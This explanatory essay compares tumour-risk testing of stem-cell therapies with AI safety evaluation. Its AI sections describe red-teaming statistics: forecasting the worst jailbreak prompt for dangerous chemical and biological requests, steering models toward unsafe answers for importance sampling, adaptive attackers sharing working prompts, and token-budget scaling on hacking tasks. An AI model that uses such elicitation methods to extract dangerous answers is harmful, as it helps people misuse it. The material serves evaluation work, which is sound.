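An evaluator who tries 10,000 prompts on an AI model and sees no harmful answer can put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. That still allows 300 failures per million uses. To lower that bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need 3 million prompts without a failure.

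The corrections from cell testing seem to apply here too, though this is an inference. If the model's tools crashed before it could attempt a task, the run is like a mouse whose transplant died, and the evaluator should leave it out of n. An automated grader that recognises only half of the harmful answers has the same effect as stem cells that fail to form colonies. Missing half of the answers doubles the bound to 600 failures per million.

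### One try or several

A failure rate measured by asking each question once does not show how the failures are distributed. A model that gets 97% of answers right might always fail the same 3% of questions, or it might fail every question 3% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

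The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. They apparently had the abilities they needed but did not use them every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these scores don't show how models perform on easy questions in general. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a model's average score could hide a much weaker area.

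Safety tests should score a model over several tries, because a malicious user can keep trying. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent tries, 59 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success, although the user still has to recognise it. A single-try score therefore understates a dangerous ability and overstates the strength of a safeguard. A screener should count a dangerous task as solved if any try succeeds, and credit a safeguard only for prompts on which it held in every try.

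### Estimating rates too low to observe

With 10,000 samples, an evaluator can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 10 million from zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating such low rates. The rare event was a language model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely continuation of randomly generated text. Because the models were very small, the researchers could run about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then estimated those rates from about 65,000 runs.

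One method was importance sampling. The evaluator deliberately draws inputs that are more likely to cause the event, then corrects for the bias:

rate = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if input x causes the event and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of that input in ordinary use, and Q(x) is its probability in the biased sample. Suppose the inputs that cause failures are 10,000 times as common in the biased sample as in ordinary use, and 1,000 samples produce ten failures. Each failure counts as 1/10,000, so the estimated rate is (10 × 1/10,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would take about a million runs to produce one failure.

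Wu and Hilton also extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The main version of their method splits the activations from each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method can produce an estimate even if none of the real runs fails, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

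Importance sampling tended to do better in that comparison, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested both methods on the same models and found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. That estimate is no more informative than a clean test. Recombining activations avoided the zeros but overestimated the rates, especially the lowest ones. The earlier comparison had partly hidden the zeros because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true rates before scoring them, which a developer who doesn't know the true rates can't do.

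Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages. They give each set of activations a score s, which measures how close the model is to choosing the token, and set a series of rising thresholds L1, L2 and so on up to LK:

P(s ≥ LK) = P(s ≥ L1) × P(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) × … × P(s ≥ LK | s ≥ LK−1)

If there are six thresholds and the chance of passing each one, having passed those before it, is one in ten, the chance of passing all six is one in a million. The evaluator can measure each one-in-ten chance with a modest number of samples.

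This method's estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations, but their errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated did better. A safety evaluator might prefer that method, since an underestimate could lead to a harmful release while an overestimate might only lead to more testing.

These experiments used models with one to four layers and single-token failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to complete answers. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the researchers steer a model towards unsafe answers, sample from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This takes far fewer samples than sampling from the original model until it fails.

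### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues measure how often each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Even a prompt that works only 1% of the time provides information about more dangerous prompts that the evaluator hasn't tried.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

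−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose, for example, that the most effective prompt in 100 works one time in 3,000, and the most effective in 1,000 works one time in 55. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm halves with each tenfold increase in prompts. The formula then predicts a logarithm of −2 for the most effective prompt in 10,000, which means it would work about one time in seven. The most effective in 100,000 would work more than one time in three.

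Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer will be harmful if users send n different prompts once each:

1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − pn)

This extends the formula for the mice by giving each trial its own probability. The overall risk could be high even when no single prompt worked often.

The team tested its forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true elicitation probability. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

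Some misses were very large. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. This may be partly because most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be tiny. A smaller and more realistic experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective prompt would work more than half of the time.

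A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover six orders of magnitude, at least twice as many as any of these tests covered. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but this would be hard to check at that scale before release.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same forecasting method to agents and fine-tunes them so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst failures. The paper also notes that importance sampling and staged methods cause many failures during the evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Forecasting can avoid this by extrapolating from milder cases.

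### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The simple bounds assume that the trials are a random sample of what will happen later. A well-mixed suspension of cells comes close to this, but clumps can make the bounds wrong. If the stem cells in a product were in clumps of ten, an average of one stem cell in 5 million would mean one clump in 50 million cells. A sample of 15 million cells would then contain no stem cells 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the stem cells were separate.

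Test prompts are much further from a random sample. Testers often write prompts to provoke failures, so the failure rate in a test may be higher than in ordinary use. It may also be lower, because users try things that the testers did not consider. Suppose 1% of requests are of a kind that no tester tried, and the model fails on 5% of them. The model would then fail 500 times per million requests, and no number of clean results on other kinds of prompts would reveal these failures. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which helps as long as users' behaviour doesn't change.

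Some users will also search for failures. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a user who tried 10,000 random prompts would have a 95% chance of finding one that worked. A user who learned from each attempt would probably need fewer. Once a user shared a working prompt, other people could use it directly, and the original failure rate would be irrelevant. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt to the model's answers.

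Related prompts cause a different problem because their results are correlated. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 7,725 prompts, 25 wordings each of 309 questions. If a model gave no harmful answers to such a set, the bound would be about 390 failures per million by the rule of three. But if the 25 wordings of each question always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 309 independent trials, and the bound would be about 9,700 per million.

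The right figure is probably somewhere in between. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wordings per question and r is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 7,725 prompts give about as much information as 594 independent ones, and the bound is about 5,000 failures per million.

Correlation also makes it harder to judge the forecasting methods. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 prompts to an evaluation set and used it to predict, fairly closely, how dangerous the worst of the other prompts would be. However, if they assigned the prompts individually, nearly every question would have had wordings in both groups, so the result would be stronger evidence about new wordings than about new questions.

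Animal studies can have the same weakness. If one technician injects ten mice from a single vial, a mistake in preparing that vial affects all ten, and the formula will overstate how much the extra mice add. A laboratory can reduce the problem by preparing several vials separately. An AI evaluator can write more distinct questions instead of more versions of the same ones, and report the number of questions and the number of versions with the bound.

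## Setting the dose and the safety margin

A detection limit is a percentage, but what matters to the patient is how many stem cells arrive with the graft. To find out how many could remain in a product that passed its test, a developer multiplies the limit by the dose:

stem cells that could remain = detection limit × cells in the dose

Quantitative PCR usually can't detect stem cells below 0.002% of the cells tested, so a dose of 5 million cells could contain 100 undetected stem cells. Some treatments need much larger doses. *Scalable manufacturing of clinical‐grade differentiated cardiomyocytes derived from human‐induced pluripotent stem cells* (Morita, Kishino and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that repairing one patient's heart takes more than a billion heart muscle cells. A dose of a billion cells could contain 20,000 undetected stem cells.

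To judge those numbers, a developer needs to know how many stem cells it takes to start a tumour. In *Tumorigenicity-associated characteristics of human iPS cell lines* (2018), Yasuda, Kusakawa and colleagues injected iPS cells into NOG mice together with Matrigel, supporting fibroblasts and a drug that keeps separated stem cells alive. Over 16 weeks, tumours grew in none of the ten mice given 10 cells, two of the ten given 100, seven of the ten given 1,000 and eight of the ten given 10,000.

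The TPD50 of 631 cells comes from these counts. For each tenfold step in dose, the team took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale and weighted it by the extra share of mice with tumours:

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.8, and 10^2.8 = 631

The last term assumes that 100,000 cells, a dose the team did not test, would cause tumours in every mouse. The 95% confidence interval runs from 223 to 1,783 cells.

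| Detection limit | Dose | Stem cells that could remain | Compared with the TPD50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 5 million | 100 | 16% |
| 0.002% | 1 billion | 20,000 | 32 times |
| 1 in 5 million | 5 million | 1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 5 million | 1 billion | 200 | 32% |

The improved culture test, which has a detection limit of 1 in 5 million, is sensitive enough for the small dose. For the large dose it could still miss 200 stem cells, twice the number that caused tumours in two of ten mice. To reduce that to 10 cells, the laboratory would need a limit of 1 in 100 million, which by the rule of three means sampling 300 million cells. Morita's group harvests a little over a billion purified heart cells from a ten-layer culture plate, so the test would use more than a quarter of the harvest.

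Removing the stem cells is easier than proving that they are absent. The same group grows its product with lactate instead of glucose and glutamine, because heart muscle cells can live on lactate and stem cells can't. This makes the product more than 99% pure. But 1% of a billion cells is 10 million, and we can't tell from the purity figure whether those are harmless cells of another type.

### Whether a safe number exists

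None of the ten mice given 10 cells developed a tumour. With so few mice, the true tumour rate at that dose could be as high as 26%, so the result does not show that 10 cells is a safe dose.

Suppose each stem cell has the same small chance q of starting a tumour, whatever the others do. Then

chance of a tumour from N cells = 1 − (1 − q)^N

A TPD50 of 631 makes q about one in 900. The formula then predicts tumours in 1% of mice at 10 cells, 10% at 100, 67% at 1,000 and practically all at 10,000. These predictions fit the results fairly well at the three lower doses but not at 10,000 cells, where two mice had no tumour, so the mice or the injections probably differed in some way that the formula leaves out. If the formula is roughly right for small numbers of cells, there is no safe threshold, and each additional stem cell adds a little risk.

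Wang's observation that stem cells survive and grow in clusters suggests the opposite. If so, a few isolated cells might be almost harmless, and there would be a real threshold. The mouse data can't show whether one exists, because a group of ten mice would usually miss a 1% tumour risk from a dose of 10 cells. A developer can therefore report only the highest dose at which no tumour appeared, which toxicologists call a no-observed-adverse-effect level.

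Even the figure of 631 may not hold for another product. Without the survival drug, Yasuda and colleagues measured a TPD50 of 4,642. When they replaced the fibroblasts with mesenchymal stem cells, even 10,000 iPS cells caused no tumours. They also injected 30,000 cells from each of ten iPS lines, and the share of mice with tumours ranged from 17% to 100%, depending on the line. A developer who uses 631 for a different cell line could be far too cautious or not cautious enough.

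### From the mouse to the patient

For an ordinary drug, toxicologists give groups of animals different doses, some well above the planned human dose, and look for the highest one that does no harm. They then divide that dose by a safety factor. For chemicals in food, the usual factor is 100, which allows a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another factor of ten for differences among people.

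Cell therapies don't fit this scheme well because a mouse often can't hold a human dose. Developers instead use the *maximum feasible dose*, the largest number of cells that an animal can receive at the chosen site. It depends on how much fluid the tissue can take and how concentrated the cells can be before they clump or block the needle. If a mouse can take 10 million cells under the skin, it receives 1% of a billion-cell human dose. With a stem cell impurity of 0.002%, the mouse would receive 200 stem cells and the patient 20,000.

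Scaling the dose by body weight, as toxicologists do for many drugs, would make the test even weaker. A 25-gram mouse would get about 360,000 cells, seven of them stem cells. Such a study would be close to worthless, because a tumour probably depends on how many stem cells settle together rather than the size of the animal. Using 100 mice would not solve the problem either. Together they would receive the whole human dose, but no mouse would have 20,000 stem cells in one place.

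A spiked control can partly make up for this. The laboratory can add 20,000 stem cells to the 10 million cells that a mouse can hold, so that the mouse receives as much of that impurity as the patient would. If the product also contains transformed cells, each mouse would still receive only a hundredth of the patient's dose of them.

Because animal doses are an imperfect guide, the first human trials usually start low and go up in steps, often by a factor of about three. A trial might go from 10 million cells to 30 million, 100 million, 300 million and a billion. The starting dose should be high enough that it might help, since doctors usually can't take the cells out again and may not be able to give the patient a second transplant. Investigators treat one patient, wait, and treat the next. They review the results for the whole group before raising the dose.

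A pause of a few weeks can reveal an immune reaction or an irregular heartbeat, but it is usually too short for a tumour to appear. Even in Yasuda and colleagues' very permissive mice, the first tumours from the ten lines took four to nine weeks to appear. The groups are also so small that if three patients remain free of tumours, the 95% upper bound on the tumour rate is still 63%. Stepwise dosing mainly limits how many patients receive a large dose before anyone discovers a problem, and does little to show that the dose is safe.

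### How many people one product can reach

The dose affects each patient's risk, but a mistake in a cell bank affects everyone who receives cells from it. If contamination gave 1% of patients tumours, it would harm one person in a trial of 100 and 100 people once doctors had treated 10,000.

*Safety Testing of Human Allogeneic Cells* (2024), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on donor cells that manufacturers multiply in culture, ties the extent of testing to how far the cells can multiply, the manufacturer's reagents and the number of people the product can treat. Banks of iPS and embryonic stem cells get the full set of tests, as do other cells that can multiply enough to treat many people. Cells that can treat only a limited number get a shorter list, partly because a full search for viruses is not feasible on a small batch. For cells that barely multiply and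 go to one person or a few, the FDA does not recommend virus or chromosome tests but still requires sterility and purity tests.

Much of the draft concerns viruses and microbes, but the FDA also warns that long culture can produce tumour-forming cells. The agency does not seem to have finalised the draft. The FDA's list, *Cellular & Gene Therapy Guidances*, still marked it as a draft in March 2026. AABB's *FDA Publishes Two CGT Product Development Guidances* (2026) covers two other documents that the agency issued in August.

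### What counts as a dose for an AI model

An AI model has no single equivalent of the cell count. A user may raise their chance of success by letting the model work on a task for longer, trying the task more often or training the model further. The number of users is more like the number of patients, because it determines how many people could misuse the model. These parallels are inferences, but they help show what a test has left out.

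The amount of computation a model uses on each task is the closest match to the number of cells in one dose. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, and every test has to set a limit on it.

*The number of attempts* matters most when the user can recognise a success. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not. A hacker can run a program to see if it works, but someone trying to make a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to check one answer. Extra attempts should therefore help more with hacking than with biology.

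*Further training* can also count as a dose, measured by the demonstrations or computing power it takes to bring out a dangerous ability.

The FDA's approach seems most useful for matching the amount of testing to the number of users. A developer could require more testing for a model that millions of people will use than for one that stays inside a small research group. Models with open weights would belong in the most demanding tier, alongside iPS cells, because people can make unlimited copies of them. But the comparison could make small releases seem safer than they are, because a tumour harms one patient, while a single user with a sufficiently dangerous model could harm a great many people.

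### An ability that a short test would have missed

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found and verified the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

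For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

A short test would probably have found nothing. One agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, and the model found the attack only because another agent kept working on the idea. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model apparently had most of what it needed from the start but took days to put it together.

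Anthropic's other main result shows how hard it can be to separate effort from elicitation. The target was a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The model ended its first runs by concluding that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then told it, in several short, non-technical messages, to look for original ideas and not to switch to another cipher. Three days after the last of these messages, it found the main idea, and after a billion output tokens it had an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best. Neither the time nor the encouragement would necessarily have been enough alone.

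Both results are single points on a curve. Anthropic does not report how often a 60-hour run succeeds, or what the same agents achieve in six hours. Finding out for many tasks would be very expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 71 hacking challenges and runs each one five times per model. At $100,000 a run, that would cost $35.5 million per model. An attacker needs to pay for only one target, but an evaluator can't spend that much on every task, much as the mouse can't hold the full dose.

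### Measured curves of success against effort

Researchers have measured dose-response curves for ordinary tasks, with tokens as the dose. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports tests on hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. The average run at the highest limit cost around $10, which many evaluators could afford.

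In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance did not plateau.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how far the pattern extends beyond hacking. They gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow on tests of mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget to make the gains easier to compare. This assumes that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

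| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
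| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small, but its budget grew by less than half, and all six models were still improving when the test stopped. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems and the gains varied greatly between models.

A flat curve may also result from how the test was run. HealthBench scores barely changed with more tokens, yet they rose by 14 points when the researchers counted a model's best answer instead of its first. McFadyen and colleagues warn that different tools or another way of dividing the effort could produce larger gains where they found little with their method.

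According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a score that is still rising with compute is only a lower bound on capability. AISI also estimated how long a human would need for the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours when models had 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours when they had 50 million. In earlier tests with the smaller budget, AISI found that this time doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so an evaluator with the smaller budget could underestimate the best models by that much progress.

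The curve changes with each generation of models, much as the TPD50 changes with the cell line. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so an evaluator can't measure the curve once and reuse it. Tokens also get cheaper, so an attacker can buy a larger dose for the same money.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on hacking challenges and counted a model's success rate as flat if it rose by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in the token budget. None of the models had levelled off by that standard at 50 million tokens. As with stem cell doses, evaluators can report a budget at which they saw no success, but they can't conclude that a larger one would be safe.

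### Thresholds and margins in AI frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that name the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each one requires. A capability threshold in such a framework resembles a limit on stem cells in a product. The threshold is useful only if a test can measure the capability and the threshold leaves a margin for what the test misses.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July describes most of its thresholds in words. One is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

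The threshold for automated AI research is more precise. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic measures capability growth by combining computing power and efficiency. If that measure normally grew ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. Someone could check this number, but it measures a consequence of the ability rather than how much effort it takes to bring the ability out.

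None of Anthropic's thresholds has a numerical safety margin. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but the policy did not specify a distance.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) also defines its thresholds in words. For example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI chooses in advance the test scores that indicate a model may have reached a level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) adds an alert threshold, which should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. The first version, from 2024, came closer to setting a dose, because the company aimed to repeat the tests whenever the effective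 computing power behind its models grew sixfold. But it did not show how much a dangerous ability could grow between tests.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is the only one of the four that explicitly requires a safety margin. Companies that sign it must account for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and for improvements after the assessment, but they choose the size of the margin.

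In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure what the companies wrote down, so a company may do better in practice. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since then.

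None of these thresholds appears to rest on a measured relation between effort and dangerous ability. Cell developers are only somewhat better off. They can compare the amount of impurity in a dose with an amount that caused tumours in an experiment, but their dose-response curve comes from mice, and they have to guess how it applies to people.

AISI's curves would allow a similar calculation for hacking. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose a developer considers a 50% success rate dangerous. If the success rate kept rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens, 325 times the smaller budget. Toxicologists would consider a margin of 325 generous, but for an AI model it could give almost no protection, because 650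 million tokens would cost a few hundred dollars at the prices AISI paid. A margin for AI models should therefore start from what a serious attacker could spend, and the HAWK result suggests testing at least a few tasks at $100,000 or more.

Extending the line also assumes that the curve has no sudden jumps. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A few very long runs on the hardest tasks would test that assumption better than many more short ones.

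## Testing where the product will live

A dose limit for stem cells applies only to the site where it was measured. The surrounding tissue can kill a stray cell or help it grow, so the same number of cells may be harmless in one organ and form a tumour in another. An AI model's surroundings matter too, because its tools, its memory and the other agents it works with affect what it can do and what it tends to do.

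### Two tests of the first retinal sheet

The first iPS cell therapy to reach a patient was a sheet of RPE cells for wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages the centre of the retina. Researchers in Kobe, Japan, made the cells from the patient's own skin and began the clinical study in 2014, but later paused it. They planned to place 40,000 to 80,000 cells under the retina. Because the immune system tolerates the body's own cells, the team could not rely on it to destroy a leftover stem cell.

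Before the study began, Kanemura and colleagues tested the product under the skin of NOG mice, the most sensitive strain in their HeLa experiments, and under the retina of nude rats, the same site as in the patients. They chose rats for the retinal test because a mouse's eye is too small for reliable surgery and the brown RPE cells are easy to see in an albino rat's eye.

| | Under the skin of NOG mice | Under the retina of nude rats |
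|---|---|---|
| TPD50 for iPS cells | About 130 | About 55,000 |
| TPD50 for HeLa cells | About 13 | About 21 |
| RPE cells per animal | 1 million | 8,000–15,000 |
| Share of the patient's dose | 12 to 25 times | 10–38% |
| Animals with tumours | 0 of 65 | 0 of 26 |

The figure of 55,000 comes from Kawamata and colleagues, who described the same programme a year later. By then the team had tested 71 mice and 36 rats and had still found no tumours.

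The rat test could hardly have revealed leftover stem cells. Even a sheet made entirely of stem cells would have contained far fewer cells than the TPD50. If 1% of a 15,000-cell sheet were stem cells (500 times the proportion that quantitative PCR can detect), and each had the same independent chance of starting a tumour, a rat would develop one about 0.2% of the time. At that rate, 26 rats would all stay free of tumours about 95% of the time. Kanemura and colleagues wrote that the rat test would "always" be negative for a small number of leftover stem cells.

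They ran it to look for other dangerous cells, such as transformed cells or cells that had only partly turned into RPE. By the same calculation, if every sheet contained one cell that behaved like HeLa, the chance of at least one tumour among the 26 rats would be 58%. With three such cells per sheet, it would be 92%.

### The protein that kills stem cells

HeLa cells grew readily in the rats' eyes, so something there must have affected the stem cells in particular. The likely cause is pigment epithelium-derived factor (PEDF), a protein that RPE cells release. In *Pigment Epithelium-Derived Factor Secreted from Retinal Pigment Epithelium Facilitates Apoptotic Cell Death*, Kanemura, Go and colleagues (2013) grew iPS cells above a layer of RPE cells, in inserts with a porous base that let the two share the same fluid. Many of the iPS cells died.

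The team then tested proteins that RPE cells make in large amounts. Two other candidates had little effect on the growth of iPS cells, but an antibody that blocks PEDF saved almost half of them. Purified PEDF also killed iPS cells and embryonic stem cells, but this took 50 micrograms per millilitre, while fluid from RPE cells contained only a little over one. The team suspected that the purified protein was less active than the natural one. Other factors may also have contributed, since blocking PEDF did not save all the cells.

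HeLa cells were much less sensitive to the fluid, which fits the results in rats. Kawamata and colleagues also grew iPS cells above heart muscle cells and nerve cells, and neither slowed the iPS cells' growth. A developer of a heart or brain treatment therefore can't assume that its product would suppress stem cells as RPE does.

PEDF probably does not explain the whole 400-fold difference between the two sites, because the mice had weaker immune systems than the rats and most of them received the cells in Matrigel. HeLa cells, by contrast, formed tumours more easily in the eye than under the skin. Without Matrigel, it took about 9,300 HeLa cells to produce tumours under the skin of half the NOG mice, compared with 21 under the retinas of half the rats.

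PEDF also makes the mouse results harder to interpret. The TPD50 of 130 came from iPS cells on their own, whereas a stem cell in the product would have been surrounded by a million RPE cells. In the 2013 study, a sheet of 250,000 RPE cells suppressed tumours from iPS cells under the skin of NOG mice. Gropp and colleagues found that RPE cells made their test about a hundred times less sensitive.

If the loss was similar here, the mouse study could easily have missed stem cells. A million RPE cells with 0.002% stem cells would contain 20 of them. A study of 65 mice would almost certainly produce a tumour if the TPD50 were 130, but would have only about a 7% chance of doing so if it were 13,000. The clean result in mice is therefore weaker evidence about stem cells than it first appears, and the team's PCR test, which found no trace of LIN28, may be the better evidence.

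### The same cells in other organs

Tamura, Tahara and colleagues (2024) injected one line of human iPS cells into several parts of the body in NOG mice (*Study on the Extrapolability of Current Tumorgenicity Test With Mice*). Using a single mouse strain removes the differences between species and strains that complicate the retinal comparison.

| Site in NOG mice | TPD50 for iPS cells |
|---|---|
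| Under the skin, with Matrigel | 215 |
| Striatum, deep in the brain | 1,000 |
| Liver | 46,400 |
| Tail vein | No tumours at 10 million |

The liver tolerated 46 times as many iPS cells as the brain. The result for the vein may be too reassuring, though. When the team injected mouse stem cells into the veins of mice of the same strain, tumours did grow, some of them in the lungs, heart and ovaries, with a TPD50 of 3 million to 6 million cells. Human cells may survive less well in a mouse's bloodstream than a patient's own cells would in the patient's.

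Tamura and colleagues estimated when a treatment becomes risky from the smallest dose of stem cells that caused a tumour in any of their mouse models, which was 1,000 cells in the liver and 100 in the brain. If PCR can miss stem cells that make up 0.001% of a product, the risk starts to rise at about 100 million transplanted liver cells but only 10 million nerve cells. With the same test result, a liver patient could therefore receive ten times as many cells.

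The site also affects how many HeLa cells are needed to form a tumour. Takei, Morioka and colleagues (2020), in *Quality assessment tests for tumorigenicity of human iPS cell-derived cartilage*, placed HeLa cells in damaged knee joints of nude rats. None of the eight rats given 10,000 cells developed a knee tumour, but six of the eight given 100,000 did. In the retinal study, about 21 HeLa cells were enough to produce tumours in half the nude rats.

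The team used the knee result to set a dose. A culture test had shown that 150 milligrams of cartilage contained fewer than 100 HeLa-like cells, so 15 grams should contain fewer than 10,000. Fifteen grams would cover 68 square centimetres of damaged joint surface, more than most patients need. But the knee result came from only eight rats, so the true tumour rate at 10,000 cells could be as high as 31%. Takei and colleagues also warn that a patient's knee may be less resistant than a rat's, and that transformed cells may be more malignant than HeLa.

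### A sensitive site or a realistic one

A developer usually has to choose between a site where stray cells grow easily and one that resembles the patient's. A technician can inject many cells under the skin, see a lump early and repeat the procedure in enough animals for statistics. But cells that form a tumour under the skin might never have formed one in the patient's eye. Testing in the animal's eye avoids that problem, but the eye holds fewer cells and the surgery is difficult. Choosing an animal involves a similar compromise. Takei and colleagues used nude rats because these were the largest immunodeficient animals available, although NOG mice have weaker immune defences.

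Kanemura and colleagues cite an FDA commentary according to which results from other sites are not relevant, because they do not show how the cells behave in the intended tissue. That seems too strict for the retinal sheet, since the more realistic test, in the eye, could not detect the sheet's best-known hazard. The team used the skin test as quality control, to find out whether the product contained any dangerous cells, and the eye test to check what the product would do in place. A developer needs both tests when they miss such different problems.

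### Cells that appeared only after implantation

A test before transplantation can also fail because the dangerous cell type does not exist yet. *Identification and removal of unexpected proliferative off-target cells* (Hiyoshi, Sakuma and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in iPS-derived islet cells, which release insulin and could treat type 1 diabetes.

Earlier versions of such products often contained immature cells that formed fluid-filled cysts. *Studies on removal of off-target cells for clinical application* (Hiyoshi, 2025) describes a study by other researchers in which grafts with 2–10% unintended cells grew more than tenfold within 200 days in all eight animals. The team had reduced these immature cells until it found none in a sample of about 10,000 cells. But a patient needs 100 million to a billion cells, so the team gave many mice 2 million to 4 million each and watched them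 for about six months.

Unexpected growths appeared in 12 of 96 mice, compared with 38 of 45 given an earlier version of the product. The growths contained dividing human cells but were neither islet cells nor cysts. If each growth began separately, there was about one for every 16 million to 32 million implanted cells. A patient who received 100 million cells could then expect three to six growths.

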